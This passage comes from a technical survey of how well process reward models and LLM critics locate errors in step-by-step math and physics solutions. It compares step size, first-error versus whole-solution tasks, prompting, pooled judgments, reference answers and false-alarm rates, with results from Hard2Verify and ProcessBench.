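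Merging steps would have a similar effect, but it would depend on where the blocks begin and end. An evaluator that missed by one step would get credit only if the step it chose and the correct step were in the same block. If twelve steps form four blocks of three, eight of the eleven pairs of neighbouring steps share a block.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair test of step size should use the same solutions, the same evaluator and the same definition of an error, and change only where the solutions are divided into steps. If each step size requires its own trained PRM, the PRMs should start from the same model and train on the same solutions, and the test should control for the number of labels. It should also report one measure that means the same thing at every step size.

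To compare how well a critic model locates errors at different step sizes, researchers could convert its answers for small steps into answers for blocks. Suppose the model checks twelve separate steps and identifies the erroneous one 40% of the time. Its answer falls in the right block of three steps 55% of the time. When it checks the four blocks directly, it identifies the right one 60% of the time. Of the 20-point gain from 40% to 60%, 15 points come from the easier target and 5 from reading larger units. Random guessing would find the right block 25% of the time with either method.

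None of the experiments above does all of this, and some comparisons of step size change almost everything else too. In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) assume in their theory that finer checking is more accurate. Their experiment compares Math-Shepherd, which scores steps, with a Qwen reward model that scores whole solutions, and uses a different search method for each. The step-level method solved more MATH problems, 76.1% against 73.8%, but the cause could be the model, the search or the step size. The step-level method did worse on easy problems with both small and large computing budgets, although Krasniqi and colleagues describe it as better at all difficulties when the budget is large.

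*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses "granularity" differently, to mean the number of steps a model writes between checks. This number affects how efficiently a search uses its evaluator, so a good result doesn't mean the evaluator became more accurate.

Experiments that vary step size while training a model to solve problems provide only indirect evidence about evaluator accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for steps that raised its own probability of giving the correct answer. Steps of about 350 tokens worked best on three of four sets of competition problems, and 450 worked best on the fourth. On MATH, accuracy was 86.5% with 350-token steps, 83.6% with 150-token steps and 79.3% when every sentence was a step. These figures measure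 how well the trained model solves problems. No evaluator judged whether its steps were correct, so the results don't support using 350-token steps to find errors. The same limitation applies to the large differences that Ding and colleagues found between ways of cutting solutions into steps for training.

| Experiment | What changed | Same solutions in the test? | Same evaluator? | What the result measures |
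|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | Extra steps | No, padding added | Yes | Correlation with correct answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Scoring positions | Yes | Yes | Choice of solution |
| Hu and colleagues | Merged training steps | Yes | Retrained, with extra examples | Choice of solution |
| Lin and colleagues | Training labels | Yes | Same base model, different number of labels | Verdict on the whole response |
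| Yeadon and colleagues | Accepted distance from the label | Yes | Yes | Location of the first error |
| Krasniqi and colleagues | Whole solutions or steps | No, different search | No | Problems solved |
| Li and colleagues | Step length in training | No | No correctness evaluator | Problems solved |

Liu and colleagues come closest to changing only where solutions are divided into steps, and Lin and colleagues have the best common measure for comparing step sizes. Yeadon and colleagues directly measure how well models locate errors, but they didn't test the models on the same solutions divided into larger steps. These results support labelling small units when training an evaluator, provided that each unit is clear enough to judge. They don't establish the best step size to give an evaluator when it checks for errors.

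## Judging every step, naming the first error, or judging the whole solution

An evaluator can label every step, name the first error, or give a single verdict on the whole solution. Changing which of these it is asked to do can affect its score as much as changing the steps. Hard2Verify makes the three tasks easy to compare because it uses the same 200 solutions, steps and human labels for each.

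### Three tasks on the same solutions

In the step task, the evaluator labels every step correct or incorrect, and Pandit and colleagues pool the results for all 1,860 steps. The whole-solution task uses the same labels and counts a solution as correct only if every step is labeled correct. This rule applies to both the annotators' labels and the evaluator's. The published percentages imply that 42 solutions are correct by this rule and 158 are flawed. The first-error task uses a separate prompt, and the evaluator gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

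All three tasks use balanced F1, which combines accuracy on correct items with accuracy on incorrect ones. In the first-error task, the evaluator gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step where the first error occurs. When judging single steps, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct ones and caught 78.7% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced F1 of 85.8.

| Evaluator | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
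|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Weak evaluators score badly mainly because they call nearly every step correct. An evaluator that accepted every step would have a balanced F1 of zero. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps but caught only 10.1% of the incorrect ones. In the first-error task it located 2 of the 158 errors, although it scored 58.0 on ProcessBench.

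Random guessing would score well below 50 on finding the first error, because a guesser would also have to pick the right step. A guesser who rejected half the solutions and chose a step at random in each would accept 50% of the correct solutions but locate only about 5% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of about 10. Pandit and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing first-error scores below 50 as worse than random guessing. The large Qwen PRM's 37.3 is poor but well above chance.

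The researchers also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, the comparison favours checking, because a model that accepted all its own steps would get the same percentage for both. Catching just one error, with no false alarms, would then make its checking score higher.

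### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

The whole-solution task is the most forgiving because an evaluator can reject a flawed solution by marking any step in it as incorrect. The Qwen PRM caught only 22% of the incorrect steps but rejected 78% of the flawed solutions. Flawed solutions contain almost five incorrect steps on average, so the PRM had several chances to catch one. It could also reject a flawed solution by marking a correct step as incorrect, and it wrongly rejected 44% of the correct solutions.

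The error in the 20! example was the false factorization of 200,000. Suppose an evaluator accepted that factorization but rejected the later, true statement that 20! contains 2¹⁸. It would correctly judge the whole solution to be wrong, even though it had missed the actual error.

GPT-5 often recognized that a solution was flawed but picked the wrong step as the first error. It rejected at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the true first error in only 107. In the other 41, it either rejected a sound step before the first error or missed that error and rejected a later step. These counts are derived from the published percentages. Some of the 41 may reflect debatable labels, since experts often disagree about the exact step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats naming the wrong step as a separate kind of mistake, called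 "inaccurate step identification".

An evaluator can also name the right step without understanding the error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) tests for this with a small benchmark built from mathematicians' reports on 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, which contain 24 errors. The evaluator must quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it, and a second model compares the explanation with the mathematicians' description. In one attempt at each proof, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were right.

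Barkallah and colleagues raised the share of errors found to 66%, with about the same share of valid objections, by first having the model rewrite each proof as separate modules. Each module contains its premises, conclusion and argument, and the model checks each module separately. In an Olympiad proof, for example, one proposition shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero elements had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since a set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the proposition. Putting the proposition and the lemma side by side makes the gap easier to see.

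### Asking for every label or only the first error

A researcher who wants the first error can ask for it directly, or ask for a label on every step and take the first one marked incorrect. Pandit and colleagues tried both with 23 critic models. Labelling every step raised balanced F1 for 12 of them and lowered it for 11. The published percentages also show where the changes came from:

| Evaluator | Balanced F1, asked directly | Balanced F1, from step labels | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) |
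|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| o4-mini | 57.6 | 53.4 | 39 → 41 | 66 → 58 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps strong models find errors. That may be true of GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro located two fewer errors when it labelled every step, and its score rose by ten points only because it accepted twelve more correct solutions. All five models in the table accepted more correct solutions under this method. Seed-OSS-36B already accepted most of them, so it had little to gain, and it located a third fewer errors.

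One possible reason is that the direct prompt's instruction to "identify the first incorrect step" suggests that there is one, although the prompt allows −1 as an answer. The step prompt doesn't suggest this. With only 42 correct solutions, each one changes the accuracy on correct items by 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between the two prompts mean little. Pandit and colleagues recommend testing both prompts for each evaluator, which seems sensible because the results are so evenly split.

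### Newer models and repeated judgments

The Hard2Verify results above date from October 2025. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested models from early 2026 on the step task. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5. The researchers then used their own prompt, in which they told the model to list specific defects and the steps they affect, and to leave out vague criticisms. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

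Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the 83.1 of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the prompts differed, so this doesn't show that the newer model is worse. gpt-oss-120B, the one open model in both studies, scored 74.6 with the original prompt and 69.3 in the best of three attempts with the new one, which suggests that the prompt matters. This comparison is rough, because scores for single models are uncertain by three to seven points. A prompt that discourages vague objections may also discourage some valid ones. Opus 4.6 was right about 82% of the steps it rejected but caught only 62.5% of the incorrect steps.

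Wang and colleagues combined the judgments of several models to catch more errors. A majority vote did badly because the models seldom flagged exactly the same steps. It caught only 38–63% of the incorrect steps, and its balanced F1 was roughly 9 to 26 points lower than when the models discussed their findings and agreed on a list. For example, if five models each caught 40% of the errors independently, a majority vote would catch 32% of the errors, while rejecting every step flagged by at least one model would catch 92%. But if each model also wrongly flagged 3% of the sound steps, the second rule would reject 14% of the sound steps.

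Most of the benefit came from pooling independent judgments, and the discussion beat simple pooling in only four of six groups. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B reached 82.3 after discussion and cost $12.35 at list prices for the whole benchmark, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus 4.6. Several cheap judgments can therefore replace an expensive one for a benchmark score, if the method of combining them doesn't require agreement on the exact step.

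Barkallah and colleagues also pooled judgments on Hard2Verify, rejecting a step if any of eight runs by GPT-5.4 mini rejected it. This caught about 90% of the incorrect steps, whether the model read the original proof or checked it module by module. Checking by module reduced the number of sound steps wrongly rejected per proof by 28%. On whole proofs, it caught more of the flawed ones but was not consistently more precise, so the method's advantage depends partly on whether steps or whole proofs are scored.

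### Showing one step at a time

The evaluator read the whole solution at once in all the Hard2Verify results above except those for modules. An evaluator can also judge each step without seeing the later ones, which is closer to monitoring a model while it is still working, when there is no conclusion to check.

Yeadon and colleagues compared the two approaches with eight evaluators on their physics solutions. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

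| Measure | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Exact location of the first error | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Errors missed entirely | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The step-by-step evaluator judged each step separately, without seeing later steps, and rejected the solution if it judged any step wrong. Its prompt also instructed it to assume that the earlier steps had been checked. An evaluator that missed an error in step 2 might therefore not recheck that step when step 6 produced an absurd result. Step-by-step evaluation also needed ten calls for a ten-step solution, instead of one.

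The mathematics results suggest the opposite. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) used ProcessBench to compare models that label all the steps in one pass with the same models judging one step at a time, again with later steps hidden. ProcessBench solutions average about 7.6 steps, so the researchers also tried a majority vote over eight single passes, which takes about as much compute as judging every step separately.

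| Evaluator | One pass | Eight passes, majority vote | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

These are balanced F1 scores for locating the first error. Judging one step at a time was best for all four models, but much of the improvement over a single pass came from the extra computation. With a similar amount of computation, the advantage was between 0.8 and 3.9 points. However, on the grade-school problems, the larger DeepSeek model did worse one step at a time than in a single pass.

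The two studies differ in subject, models and prompts, so it is hard to say why they disagree. One likely factor is that the ProcessBench evaluators were small reasoning models that wrote a long analysis of each step, while the models in the physics study were prompted for only a short structured verdict. Physics errors may also be easier to notice once the conclusion is visible.

Barkallah and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on Hard2Verify, showing the evaluator the whole solution and asking about one step at a time. They also tested a version that showed each step in isolation. Both did worse than their method of checking modules. This suggests that separate calls aren't enough by themselves, and that the evaluator benefits from a clear statement of what each part assumes and proves.

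### How false alarms add up

When an evaluator rejects a solution because of a single bad step, every sound step is another chance for a false alarm. If it wrongly rejects each sound step with probability q, independently of the others, it rejects a correct solution of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an evaluator wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in 26% of sound ten-step solutions and 60% of sound thirty-step solutions. To keep the rate for thirty steps at 5%, it could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 600.

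False alarms also make the real error harder to locate, because a false alarm before it hides it. The next table assumes the same 3% false-alarm rate and an evaluator that catches the one wrong step 70% of the time.

| | 10 steps, error in step 5 | 30 steps, error in step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution wrongly rejected | 26% | 60% |
| Flawed solution rejected | 77% | 88% |
| First rejected step is the real error | 62% | 46% |
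| First rejected step is a sound one | 15% | 42% |

The evaluator appears to get better at detecting flawed solutions as they get longer, but it gets worse at locating the error. In almost half of the cases where it correctly rejects the longer solution, the first step it flags contains no error.

In practice, false alarms aren't independent. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify. If its false alarms were independent, it would have accepted about 59% of correct nine-step solutions, but it accepted 86%. UniversalPRM-7B accepted 80% of the correct steps and 28% of the correct solutions, where independence would predict 13%. The false alarms probably cluster, and many may fall on correct steps in flawed solutions. The formula therefore overstates the problem, but an evaluator with a tolerable error rate on steps can still reject most correct solutions, as UniversalPRM-7B did.

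The drop in average balanced accuracy in the physics experiment seems to come mostly from missed errors rather than false alarms, since the published figures imply that evaluators accepted about 65% of the error-free solutions with either method. Individual evaluators differed widely, though. Judging one step at a time, Anthropic's Fable 5 accepted 96.7% of the error-free solutions and DeepSeek's V4 Flash accepted 17.8%. For a ten-step solution, those rates correspond to false alarms on about 0.3% and 16% of steps.

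### Giving the evaluator the correct answer

An evaluator that knows the correct final answer can reject many flawed solutions without checking any steps. Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect by having their eight evaluators judge whole solutions with and without the reference answer.

| Measure | No answer | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Exact location of the first error | 0.261 | 0.379 |
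| Flag placed before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flag placed after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Error missed entirely | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Giving the evaluator the answer improved detection more than location. The share of flags on flawed solutions that were on the right step rose from 42% to 45%, so most of the extra correct locations came from flagging more flawed solutions. The share of flags placed too late also rose, possibly because the evaluator detected a wrong conclusion and worked backwards, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Even an answer described as unverified raised balanced accuracy to 0.712.

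The benefit was limited to solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share of errors that evaluators caught rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, the share caught fell by 8.3 points, and the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset, higher than the evaluators' average, but it could not locate any errors.

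The experiment with false reference answers, described earlier, shows how much evaluators rely on the reference. When the reference matched a solution's wrong answer, evaluators flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these flawed solutions than with the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than with no answer. Strong evaluators were also affected, with Fable 5's rate falling from 83.3% without an answer to 19.2% with the false one.

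Evaluators also flagged 58.0 percentage points more error-free solutions when a false reference answer contradicted them. In 83% of the new flags, they blamed a step in the reasoning instead of the conclusion, inventing errors to explain the mismatch. A test of whether an evaluator can check reasoning should therefore include a condition with no reference answer and separate results for solutions with correct answers.

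### Flagged steps in solutions with correct answers

If the aim is only to choose a solution with the right answer, judging the whole solution may be enough. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* also used the larger DeepSeek model to choose among eight solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. The model chose a correct solution for 51.1% of problems when judging whole solutions and 50.3% when judging one step at a time. Averaging the two scores raised this to 52.0%. The differences are small, but they show no advantage for step labels alone.

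Judging each step made the evaluator more conservative. Solutions it rated highly were more likely to have a correct answer, but it also gave low scores to many others with correct answers. When Wang and colleagues used a group of models to check 1,920 solutions to AIME 2026 problems, the models likewise flagged at least a minor defect in 505 (33%) of the 1,536 solutions with correct answers. Nobody checked all these reports by hand, so the figure could reflect faulty reasoning, false alarms or both.

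The 2025 study of reasoning models includes a manual check of this kind. The researchers took 90 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that had a correct final answer but contained a step flagged by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek evaluator. They then examined the first flagged step in each:

| What the researchers found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the solution never corrected | 32 | 35.6% |
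| Error that the solution later corrected | 8 | 8.9% |
| Correct reasoning | 21 | 23.3% |
| Harmless plan or restatement | 17 | 18.9% |
| Problem caused by segmentation | 12 | 13.3% |

Of the 90 flags, 40 (44.4%) were on real errors. In one, the solution wrongly denied that two circles meet at the origin. In another, about sharing pencils equally among three bags, the model first implied that at most one pencil could be left over, then corrected this to two. One segmentation problem occurred because two separate equations had run together on one line and looked like a single false equation.

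The 44.4% depends on the definition of an error. The eight corrected errors count under the physics rule, but not under a rule that accepts a solution again once the mistake is corrected. A rule that treats useless steps as errors could add the 17 plans and restatements, although the evaluator was prompted to ignore usefulness. Depending on the rule, 32 to 57 of the flags (36% to 63%) were justified.

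This range doesn't account for unjustified statements, which the researchers also counted as errors if they could be false. They didn't report how many of the 40 errors were unjustified statements. Under the physics rule, any that turned out to be true would be false alarms. The 21 flags on correct reasoning are false alarms under any of these rules, and the 12 segmentation problems might have disappeared if the same text had been split differently.
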